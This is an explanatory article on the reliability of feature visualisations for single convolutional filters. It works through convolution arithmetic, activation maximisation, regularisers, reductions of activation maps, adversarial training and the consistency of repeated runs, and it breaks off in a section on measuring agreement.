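# The reliability of feature visualisations for single convolutional filters

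## What a filter is, and what it would mean to trust a picture of it

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A computer searches for an image that makes one part of a trained network respond strongly, and people read the result as a picture of what that part detects. Researchers mostly apply the technique to single filters in convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for image recognition. A filter is a small set of learned numbers, and a large network has thousands of filters. A picture of fur or a car wheel is far easier to understand than a table of those numbers. How reliable the picture is depends on what the filter computes and what the reader wants to learn from it.

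### What a filter computes

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses a grid of six rows and eight columns in which 0 stands for black and 1 for white. The four middle columns are black and the others white, so every row reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1.

A simple filter might have just two weights side by side, −1 and 1. The computer lays it over the two leftmost pixels of a row, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds the products. Then it moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats. This operation is called convolution. Each sum here is the right pixel minus the left, so a row of two white pixels, four black and two white gives the output 0 −1 0 0 0 1 0. The output is 0 where neighbours match, −1 where white changes to black and 1 where black changes to white.

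The computer then usually adds a constant called the bias, which is zero here, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. The full grid of such results is the filter's activation map, which forms one channel of the layer's output.

Calling this filter an edge detector is already an interpretation, because it also responds where there is no edge. In *Convolutions*, a set of lecture slides, Fleuret applies the same two weights to a signal that climbs gradually from 0 to 4, and the output is a steady 1 along the whole slope. "Brightening filter" is a safer name. Such weights are normally learned, not chosen by hand. *Dive into Deep Learning* starts a two-weight filter at random values and trains it to reproduce the output of the mirror-image filter (1, −1); after ten rounds its weights are about 1.04 and −0.93.

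A layer applies several filters to the same input. Suppose the first layer also contains that mirror-image filter, which responds to darkening. The layer's output is then a stack of two maps, and the second layer works on the stack instead of the pixels. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, explain, a filter at this stage has separate weights for each incoming channel and sums the results into one new map. In general, a filter's response at row i and column j is

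a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v)),

where x holds the incoming channels, w the weights and b the bias, and the sum runs over every channel c and every row u and column v of the filter. Combining channels is what allows later filters to respond to compositions of simpler features, a point that Quinton and Chin, in *convolutional neural networks*, make in their lecture slides.

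The second layer of the small network has one filter, called the bar filter here, which spans five neighbouring positions. It has a weight of 1 on the leftmost position of the darkening map, a weight of 1 on the rightmost position of the brightening map, zeros everywhere else and a bias of −1. It responds when the image darkens and then brightens again four pixels later.

| Stage | Values along one row |
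|---|---|
| Input image | 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Brightening filter, after ReLU | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Darkening filter, after ReLU | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Bar filter, after ReLU | 0 1 0 |

Each value in the bar filter's map depends on a six-pixel receptive field, the region of the input that can affect the value. Receptive fields grow with depth, and grow faster where a network includes pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping, for instance, only the largest value in each small window. The pixels in a field don't all affect the value equally. The two middle pixels of the bar filter's field have no effect on it, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective area in deep networks is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

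Real networks differ from this one mainly in scale. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer alone has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13 values. Designers of still larger networks tend to repeat groups of consecutive layers, called blocks. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier built this way. If a designer stacked copies of the two layers above, each pair would be a block.

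### What kind of picture a feature visualisation is

The brightening filter's weights line up with pixels, so one can print them as an image that is dark on the left and light on the right. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that, among input patterns of bounded size, the one that activates a first-layer unit most is proportional to the unit's weights. The bar filter's weights cannot be viewed this way because they apply to channels rather than pixels.

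A feature visualisation is an image generated by optimisation to make a chosen unit respond strongly. The method, called activation maximisation, searches for x* = arg max a(x), where a(x) is the unit's response to an image x and the network's weights stay fixed. The search typically starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the response.

A "unit" is whatever single response is being explained. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Don't trust your eyes* that the literature uses the word both for a channel of a convolutional layer and for a single neuron in a fully connected layer, where every output has its own weight for every input. For a filter, the unit is usually the whole channel, at all positions of its map.

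Unlike a feature visualisation, a heatmap starts from a particular photograph and marks the pixels that mattered for a particular response. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents both kinds of picture. Its heatmap, called a saliency map, measures how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if each pixel of a given photograph changed slightly. Its synthesised class image is "not specific to any particular image". A heatmap can therefore be right about one photograph and of little use for the next, whereas a feature visualisation is meant to describe the unit in general, which is a bigger claim and harder to check.

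An alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that produce the highest responses. These natural examples have the advantage of being real, but Erhan and colleagues saw problems with them. One has to decide how many to keep and how to work out what they share, and it is hard to see which part of each image caused the response. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) adds that optimisation can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph that excites a filter shows a dog on grass, one cannot tell from the photographs alone whether the filter is responding to the fur or the grass.

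Olah and colleagues acknowledge that natural examples have the advantage of showing a filter's weak and middling responses as well as its strongest, while optimisation generally yields one extreme case. People often waste this advantage by looking only at the top few photographs. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) points out that the whole pattern a filter has learned is visible only when the weaker responses are shown too.

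### Why people read single filters, and how the practice developed

Researchers can study a layer's units as a group or one at a time. Yosinski and colleagues describe both approaches, and concede that a unit's contribution depends on the other units in its layer. Studying single units is attractive partly because people can work with a list of named detectors, but it has also had practical results. Yosinski and colleagues recall that an earlier technique for visualising hidden units prompted a switch to smaller filters, which led to the best performance on the ImageNet benchmark in 2013. Geirhos and colleagues list later uses in neuroscience and proposals to use the images for debugging and auditing models. The images' reliability matters in auditing because an auditor who misreads a filter may approve a model that needed further checking.

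Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009 and tested it on deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two older designs, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and believed they were the first to do so. They used it to visualise output classes. Two years later, Yosinski and colleagues produced images for units at every layer and released software that displayed them beside natural examples and live activation maps.

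Much of the work in these years went into regularisers, which are penalties, image parameterisations or random transformations that steer the optimised image away from noise. Without one, optimisation tends to produce images that activate the unit but look like static. The timeline in *Feature Visualization* is largely a list of regularisers, from blurring to image-generating networks. Olah and colleagues then combined several of them and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Their recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts it to interpret directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's channels, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualisation to a model of brain responses.

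### Four things "reliable" can mean

People who call these images reliable or unreliable may have different properties in mind. The bar filter is simple enough to show how an image can have one of these properties and lack another.

The same filter may not give the same image each time. Erhan and colleagues anticipated that searches from different random starts may arrive at qualitatively the same pattern or at several, in which case one can average them, keep the one with the highest response or display them all. For the bar filter at its middle position, the two central pixels of the receptive field do not enter the calculation, so an unregularised search leaves them at their initial random values. One run might produce a solid dark bar and another two thin dark lines with a light gap, with equal responses. Such variation can be useful, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the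 search on purpose to explore the range of what a unit has learned.

Adding a regulariser that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels would favour the solid bar, so repeated runs would tend to agree, yet the filter would respond to the thin lines exactly as before. Agreement between runs therefore does not show that the image covers everything the filter responds to. Olah and colleagues warn that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one of several visibly different forms, or facets, of the same concept. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) make a related point about invariance in *Diverse feature visualizations*, which is that a single maximising image does not reveal which changes to the image would leave the response intact.

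An image can also correctly show what activates a filter most and still mislead about how the filter usually responds to photographs. The ideal bar has full contrast on both sides, but the filter activates whenever the darkening and brightening steps add up to more than 1, so a drop of 0.9 followed by a rise of 0.2 is enough. If crisp bars are rare in a set of photographs, most of the filter's activity might come from single strong edges with a faint second edge nearby. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* similarly warns that its images exceed anything in the natural distribution, and that conclusions drawn from them about what a brain region encodes may rest on quirks of the model.

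Geirhos and colleagues define unreliability in terms of behaviour on real data. In words, a visualisation method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing what the unit does on relevant test data. Their formula covers the converse, in which two units have the same visualisation but behave differently. In both cases the picture is not a dependable guide to the unit's behaviour, and no number of repeated runs would reveal the problem.

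The last question is whether the picture lets a person predict the filter's response to an image they have not seen tested. Someone who sees a solid dark bar will probably expect a slightly wider bar to work as well, but the bar filter does not respond at all to a bar five pixels wide, because the brightening step falls one position too late. The prediction fails even though the picture is correct. Conversely, a poor picture can be enough for someone to choose correctly between two very different photographs. Only experiments with human participants can settle this question directly, whereas a computer can measure at least part of the answer to the other three.

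### Consistent and fragmented images

Visualisations are consistent when they support the same reading across runs, settings or methods. Two images of a dog's head in different corners of the canvas are consistent even though their pixels differ. Judging consistency therefore requires deciding what the reading is. For example, the solid bar and the thin lines are inconsistent if the bar filter is read as "dark bar", but consistent if it is read as "darkens, then brightens four pixels on".

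Visualisations are fragmented when they show separate patterns that cannot be interpreted as a single concept. This can happen within one image, with a patch of fur in one corner and part of a car in another. The search may have failed to settle on one pattern, or the filter may be polysemantic, which means that it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. If the filter is polysemantic, a fragmented image represents it more faithfully than a coherent one. Fragmentation can also occur across runs, where each image is coherent but shows a different pattern, such as fur in one and a car in the next. Detecting this requires generating several images per filter and comparing them.

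Fragmentation across the filters of a layer or block can arise even when every image is clear and repeatable. The brightening filter's picture shows an edge with the light side on the right, and the darkening filter's shows the same edge reversed. Both are correct, but even side by side they don't show that a later filter adds the two filters' outputs at positions four pixels apart, because that information is in the second layer's weights.

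## How the image for one filter is made

Activation maximisation resembles training a network, except that the computer adjusts the image instead of the weights (Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter, 2022, *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*). The search is simple. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what number to maximise and stopping the image from turning into noise.

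### The search step by step

The aim is to find

x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)].

Here x is a candidate image and f(x) is a single number for how strongly the chosen filter responds to it. R(x) is a penalty for properties that natural images rarely have, such as abrupt changes from every pixel to the next, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Arg max" means the x that makes the bracket as large as possible, and x* is that image. The search runs as follows:

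1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image as far as the filter's layer (the forward pass) and read off the filter's activation map.
3. Reduce the map to one number, f(x), and subtract the penalty.
4. Compute the gradient of the result with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value of each pixel, how much the result would change if that value rose slightly.
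5. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the result.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the response reaches a chosen threshold or the allotted steps run out.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, the same method that supplies gradients during training. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write step 5 as

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂f/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x,

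where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes that the researcher picks by trial.

The bar filter from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its response at one position depends on six pixels, p1 to p6. While the filter is active, the response equals (p1 − p2) + (p6 − p5) − 1. The gradient is therefore +1 for p1 and p6, −1 for p2 and p5, and 0 for the two pixels in the middle. The search shown in the table uses a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, and it keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

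| Step | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After three steps the response cannot rise any further, and p3 and p4 still hold their random starting values. One practical reason for starting from noise is that a uniform grey image would have failed here. The filter's response to grey is zero and no small change to the pixels raises it, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the search cannot begin.

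In a real network, the search climbs to a nearby peak that may not be the highest, so the published image is a strong stimulus for the filter but not provably the strongest. The number of steps varies widely between studies. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 for the GoogLeNet images in *Feature Visualization*, with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each value. Eitel and colleagues used 200 to 256 steps on networks trained on brain scans. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the method to networks that control simulated agents, uses 20.

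### From an activation map to one number

A filter produces a map of responses, but step 3 needs a single number. This can be the value at the centre of the map or the average over all positions. Averaging treats the whole channel as the unit, and Olah and colleagues did this for most of their images.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that when the target is a whole channel, the search fills the image with copies of the preferred pattern, because every part of the image lies near the centre of some position's receptive field. A picture tiled with eyes therefore doesn't mean that the filter detects many eyes at once. When the target is a single position, the pattern isn't tiled this way, but large parts of the picture may barely affect the response, and the viewer cannot tell which parts.

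Averaging can also cancel out the filter altogether, a less obvious fault described in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020). For example, sliding the brightening filter, with weights (−1, +1), over the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the place where the signal brightens, but the outputs average 0, the same as for a blank signal.

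This happens with every signal. Each output is a pixel minus its left-hand neighbour, so the sum adds and subtracts every interior pixel once, leaving only the last pixel minus the first. A search that maximised this average would darken one end of the image, lighten the other and leave the random noise between them unchanged. Reinbold and Westermann make the same point about Sobel filters, a standard type of edge detector. Any filter becomes a detector of colour patches plus some pattern at the border when its output is averaged over a map.

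A ReLU prevents the cancellation by turning the output into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which sums to 1. The result therefore depends on whether the researcher reads the map before or after the ReLU, which is easy to overlook in code. For maps without a ReLU, Reinbold and Westermann propose averaging after max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in a small window. The table shows the three reductions applied to the example, with a pooling window of three values.

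| Reduction | Raw map (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) | After ReLU (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over positions | 0 | 0.2 |
| Centre position | 0 | 0 |
| Max-pooling, then mean | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The centre position scores 0 here only because the edge lies one place to its left. Reinbold and Westermann object to using the centre position for a different reason. The picture then depends on the size of the receptive field, which makes pictures from different layers or networks hard to compare.

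They also measured how much the reduction matters, using a program that takes a finished visualisation and works out which channel, or mixture of channels, the search was maximising. For 80 filters in one block of an image classifier called DenseNet, the program was close to perfect when the search had used max-pooling followed by the mean, but it failed with the plain mean and with a single position. The layers of this DenseNet end in a convolution with no ReLU after it, so one would expect positive and negative activations to cancel in the mean. The failures disappeared when the objective also rewarded images for exciting the target channels more than others, so the choice of reduction seems to matter most when the objective is activation alone. The test measures what a program can recover from an image, which may differ from what a person can see in it.

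That extra reward addresses another gap in the basic objective. Because f(x) counts only the chosen filter, nothing discourages the image from exciting other channels too. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from the output layer: an image optimised for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the "impala" unit, since the two antelopes look alike, and sometimes the unintended unit responds more strongly than the intended one. Reinbold and Westermann measured the effect across the 512 channels of a GoogLeNet layer as the angle between the target responses and those the image produced, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° is no overlap. The typical angle was about 45°, even with the extra reward. So an image can accurately show what excites a filter without showing what distinguishes that filter from others in its layer.

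### Why an unregularised search produces noise

The static that appears without a regulariser is usually called "high-frequency", because its brightness or colour changes back and forth over a pixel or two. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reported that directly optimising an image for an output class quickly produced images that people could not recognise but that the network classified with more than 99.99% confidence.

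Part of the cause lies in how gradients travel back through the network, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out. Many networks use strided convolution, in which the filter moves by more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven. It covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall inside two windows and the others inside one. If all the weights are 1, the gradient of the summed response is

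1 1 2 1 2 1 1.

Each step of the search adds a multiple of this uneven gradient to the image, so stripes build up even though the filter doesn't respond more strongly to stripes. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others and the stripes become a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues also saw less regular high-frequency patterns, which they attribute to max-pooling.

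The stripes follow correctly from the calculation, because pixels 3 and 5 count twice and brightening them is an efficient way to raise the response. Fine stripes can even be the right answer. When the response is averaged after the ReLU, the brightening filter responds most to the row 0 1 0 1 0 1, because that row has the most upward steps.

Olah and colleagues regard the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, a way of activating neurons that does not occur in real life. They think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change a network's output, but say they do not fully understand why the patterns form. An essay also titled *Feature Visualization*, on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, questions their view that the patterns are irrelevant to real use. It accepts that natural images may turn out not to contain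 such patterns, but argues that nobody has conclusively shown this and that researchers should not assume it. If photographs do contain faint versions of the patterns, a regulariser that removes them also removes part of what the filter detects.

### What each regulariser does to the image

The oldest regularisers penalise large pixel values. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared values, measured from the average colour, and it shrinks every pixel slightly towards that average at each step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes this shrinking as an operation on the image, r(x) = (1 − θ)x, where θ is a small number. Extreme colours fade, and so do pixels that do not affect the filter's activation. In the bar filter's image, the two middle pixels would drift to plain grey instead of keeping their random values. The penalty does not depend on how pixels are arranged, so a checkerboard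 gets the same penalty as two smooth patches of the same contrast.

Total variation does depend on the arrangement. In its simplest form it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|.

The row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 has a total variation of 2, and the row 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has a total variation of 7. A drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 whether it is sudden or gradual, so the penalty removes rapid alternation without pushing the search to soften clean edges. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) uses it for this reason. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) applies it very heavily. After each step that raises the activation, the computer runs 100 more iterations to look for a nearby image with the lowest total variation.

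Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar purpose. The update then takes the form

x(t+1) = r(x(t)) + ε₁ ∂f/∂x,

where r is the blur. Nguyen and colleagues note that this form also admits operations with no usable gradient of their own. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* combines a blur with the shrinking described above and sets the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero. Its appendix mentions a side effect that is easy to miss. The blur and the shrinking act at full strength on every step, however small the step is, so lowering the step size makes the regularisation much stronger. Two researchers with the same blur and different step sizes are not using the same regulariser.

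Blurring suppresses genuine edges along with the noise, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces the problem somewhat. Penalties and blurring remain standard. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) gives total variation and Gaussian blur as its two examples of how to regularise activation maximisation.

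Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns which still excite the filter after such changes can build up. In the striding example, random shifts (known as jitter) cancel the stripes. Moving the image by one pixel puts the double gradient on the pixels that previously received a single one, so over many random shifts each interior pixel receives 1.5 on average. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, a technique from Google that amplifies whatever a layer responds to in an image. The artefacts were severe when the image stayed in the same position and milder when its position changed at every step. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* adds slight rotations and reports much less high-frequency noise and crisper pictures.

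The cancellation is not always complete. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* found that blur, random scaling and jitter were the best combination, but some patterns from strided convolution remained even with all three.

Transformations can also leave marks of their own. Eitel and colleagues generated images for one channel of a brain-scan network under a range of regularisers. Rotating, shifting and resizing each produced artefacts at the edges of the image, and random cropping gave a strongly magnified, smoother picture. (Readers comparing papers should know that "jitter" in theirs means a random change of brightness.)

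The Fourier parameterisation changes what the optimiser adjusts, but not the objective or the filter's input image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the canvas to ripples a pixel or two wide, and the optimiser adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and similarly separate the colours using their correlations in the training images. A step of a given size then alters the image's broad structure more than its fine detail.

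Changing the parameterisation can affect which peak the search reaches, even though the highest peak stays where it was. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that the landscape has many peaks, each surrounded by a region from which a search will climb to it, and that changing the parameterisation enlarges some of these regions and shrinks others. Olah and colleagues are unsure whether this counts as regularisation. An ordinary pixel search keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the new parameterisation might only reach the same result faster. However, the new parameterisation still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser is switched off.

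Their full recipe combines it with transformations. At each of the 2,560 steps, the computer pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid edge artefacts, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses a similar recipe, with the same 16 pixels of padding followed by jitter, scaling and rotation. It adds L2 and total-variation penalties, works with ordinary pixels and targets a feature from a sparse autoencoder instead of a filter, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

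### Separating the filter from the regulariser

All of this makes the pictures readable, but it also makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the filter. For example, the bar filter described earlier gives a response of 1 to both a solid bar and two thin lines. The bar (1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1) has a total variation of 2 and the lines (1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1) have 4, so their scores are 1 − 2λ and 1 − 4λ. The solid bar therefore scores higher for any positive λ, purely because of the penalty. Once λ exceeds 0.5, a blank image scores higher than both, at 0.

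Nguyen and colleagues discuss images optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, which tend to show several pieces of pepper scattered over the canvas instead of one whole pepper. These images fit two explanations. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but a search that changes one pixel at a time can more easily add patches of skin than assemble a single coherent object.

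*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", because someone has decided that the result should look like a natural image before anyone looks at it. The essay on Explainable Intelligent Systems adds that researchers adjust the procedure as well as the image, and keep a change when it makes the pictures easier to understand. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it means that readable pictures cannot serve as evidence that a network's units are readable, just as a scientist who changes the analysis until a result appears has not tested the hypothesis. The essay concludes that such images show the most intelligible facet of what a unit does.

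Comparing pictures from different networks gives better evidence than the clarity of a single picture. If two networks go through the same procedure and the pictures differ, the procedure alone cannot account for the difference. Eitel and colleagues made this comparison with networks whose targets they knew. They took 136,080 slices from brain scans and added artificial lesions to about half of them, using sharp-edged squares in one dataset and soft round spots in another. A network trained on each dataset detected the lesions with an accuracy above 99%. By the third layer, some images from the first network showed sharp-edged rectangles, and an image from the second showed a dense circular pattern like a honeycomb, so the shapes must have come from the networks. A third network, trained to classify the sex of the person scanned, reached 92% accuracy but gave blurry images that the researchers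 could not interpret. They suspect that it had too little data, but the task may also have no single shape to find. The pictures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

First-layer filters allow another check, because their weights can be printed and compared with the visualisations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that regularised images look nearly the same as the filters themselves. Deeper filters can't be checked this way, but Reinbold and Westermann's program gives some indirect evidence about them. When they switched from pixels to Fourier waves and then to rescaled waves, the images looked notably different, but the program identified the target just as well from each version. An ugly, noisy image can apparently carry as much information about its target as an attractive one, though not in a form that people can use.

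### Networks that need little regularisation

A more direct way to learn what regularisers contribute is to leave them out. With ordinary networks this mostly yields noise. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried it with networks that had gone through adversarial training. For each training image, this procedure looks for the small change δ that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image:

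min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the error, y the correct label and ε the largest change allowed. A network that relies on faint pixel-level patterns does badly under this training, because a faint change is enough to disrupt them.

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers both normally and adversarially, mainly on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "crab". They then optimised images to maximise individual components of the penultimate layer, starting from noise or random photographs and using no penalties, transformations or other clean-up. The images from the normally trained network looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image, while those from the adversarially trained network showed recognisable features. There, the same component produced the same concept from different starting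 images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most. Results on the full ImageNet dataset were nearly identical.

Both networks have the same architecture, including strides and pooling, so the uneven gradients that Odena and colleagues describe cannot fully explain the noise in ordinary networks. Much of the noise must reflect what the weights have learned to respond to, which is a reason not to treat it as an artefact that is safe to remove.

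The experiment is limited evidence about single filters. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last block to produce the penultimate layer, so the components are close to whole channels, but only at the end of the network. Each component also includes signals that bypass the block's own filters. Filters in the middle layers might behave differently. More importantly, the images describe the robust network, and adversarial training changed what that network learned. Engstrom and colleagues present this training as a way of imposing a human preference on the features. Because the preference enters during training instead of during the search, the picture is more faithful to the network that produced it, but someone who needs to understand an existing, ordinary classifier cannot do so by reading the filters of a robust one.

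Researchers have continued to use regularisation for ordinary networks. Flovik's 2025 recipe uses the classical techniques, while methods such as MACO and VITAL, and earlier searches through image generators, impose stronger constraints to make the images more like photographs.

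## Whether repeated runs give the same image

Two searches for the same filter's preferred image often produce different images. How to interpret the difference depends on what changed between the searches. The table lists four possibilities.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different image may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The random starting image and the random transformations | Network, method and settings | Several images excite the filter equally, or one search stopped at a weaker peak |
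| The settings, such as the strength of the regulariser or the size of the canvas | Network and method | The image depends on a choice that the researcher made |
| The visualisation method, such as optimising pixels or Fourier waves | Network | Part of the image comes from the method |
| The network's weights, after training from a new random start | Architecture, training data and visualisation procedure | The second network learned something different, or the comparison paired the wrong filters |

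Pictures from two published papers may differ by all four changes at once. Retraining, unlike the other changes, replaces the filter itself, so a different image may correctly show a different filter.

### Why two different images can both be right

Suppose the small network from the first section has another second-layer filter, which adds the brightening and darkening maps at the same position and has a bias of zero. Its response to two neighbouring pixels is |p2 − p1|, so it detects both brightening and darkening edges. A search that starts from the pixels (0.4, 0.6) ends at (0, 1), and one that starts from (0.6, 0.4) ends at (1, 0). Both searches reach the highest possible response, 1, even though the images they produce are opposites.

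The midpoint between the two images is (0.5, 0.5), a plain grey image with a response of 0. If the objective were shaped like a single dome, the midpoint between two maxima would score at least as high as they do. An objective without this property is called non-convex and can have many separate peaks, in which case the starting image determines which peak the search reaches. The grey midpoint also shows why it is risky to average several results, which Erhan and colleagues listed as one way to handle them.

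Real filters have far more peaks, because their responses depend on thousands of pixels through layers of ReLUs and pooling. *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis by Gianluca Carloni, describes the basic search as a non-convex problem with too many solutions. If one run reaches a response of 10 and another stops at 4, the second image is a weaker stimulus and its pattern deserves less attention. Two images that both reach 10 are equally good as far as the objective is concerned.

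Visibly different images can produce almost the same response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports two versions of an image optimised for a model's face-selective brain region. The grey version reached a predicted activation of 0.339, and the colour version, which had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture, reached 0.343. The researchers chose the grey one for their main results because they judged the extra texture to be adversarial. That may well be a sensible choice, but they could not have made it from the activations alone.

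### What repeated runs have produced

Carloni ran the search six times for each class on classifiers trained on ImageNet, starting every run from the same noise image with the same parameters and random seed. The six images still differed. He shows the results for eight classes as rows of pictures but gives no similarity score.

Carloni regards such variation as intrinsic to iterative gradient calculations and does not isolate a cause. One possible cause is rounding, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the result. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small normally disappears, but when the search is near the boundary between two peaks, it can determine which peak the search reaches. A run of 2,000 steps provides many opportunities for this to happen. Another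 possible cause is a random process that the seed did not control.

He argues that this variation is useful because several similar but non-identical images reveal more of what a neuron has learned than one image does. The bar filter partly supports this, since the two middle pixels differ from run to run, which reflects the fact that they don't affect the filter's output. However, pixels also keep some of their random starting values when a search stops too early. Running the search for longer helps to tell these cases apart, because leftovers from early stopping shrink while differences that don't affect the output remain. Without such a check, differences between images might reflect what the neuron has learned or just incomplete searches.

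Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, write in their survey that searches from different random images often converge to similar results. They list techniques that researchers invented to force more variety, such as adding noise at every update or rewarding distance from a reference image. Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images to excite one unit strongly while differing from each other as much as possible. These techniques would be unnecessary if ordinary restarts covered everything a unit responds to. Restarts tend to find the peaks that are easiest to reach, which matters most for filters with several facets.

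The two accounts are compatible if "similar" means the same kind of picture and "different" refers to its details. The TRIBE researchers ran five searches from different random starts for each of seven brain regions, and found that the kind of image stayed the same within each region while the details varied. All the images for the face-selective region had facial features, for instance, but their geometry varied. (The researchers replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced, so the published grid is not a plain record of the runs.) The most consistent images, which belonged to a region that responds to places, were still hard to interpret. They showed parallel lines, which the researchers declined to read as scenes or buildings.

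How much the settings affect the image depends on the network. For the photograph classifiers, Carloni found the images broadly stable across a range of regularisation strengths. He then trained a network to tell male from female patients in chest X-rays. It reached about 80% accuracy, but the image for its "female" output changed greatly with the step size, weight decay and amount of jitter, so good performance on the task evidently does not guarantee a stable image.

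The size of the canvas also affects the image. When Carloni enlarged it from 224 to 768 pixels a side and ran five times as many steps, the "lemon" image came to include whole lemons and slices, both near and far. If a study used a larger canvas for one group of networks than for another, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference between the networks.

These experiments concern output neurons and a model of brain responses, TRIBE, which takes its features from a transformer rather than a convolutional network. No large study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured run-to-run agreement for hidden convolutional filters. Computing power is probably not the obstacle, since *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale* describes more than one million images synthesised from a convolutional network, though it uses them to follow how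 features change during training. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey, mentions studies that generated hundreds of images for output classes and clustered them to see how changes in the algorithm affected the result.

### Measuring agreement

A similarity score for two images of the same filter means little by itself, because all images from one procedure have the same dimensions, similar colours and the same smoothness from the regulariser. Similarity scores between images of different filters, made in the same way, provide a baseline.

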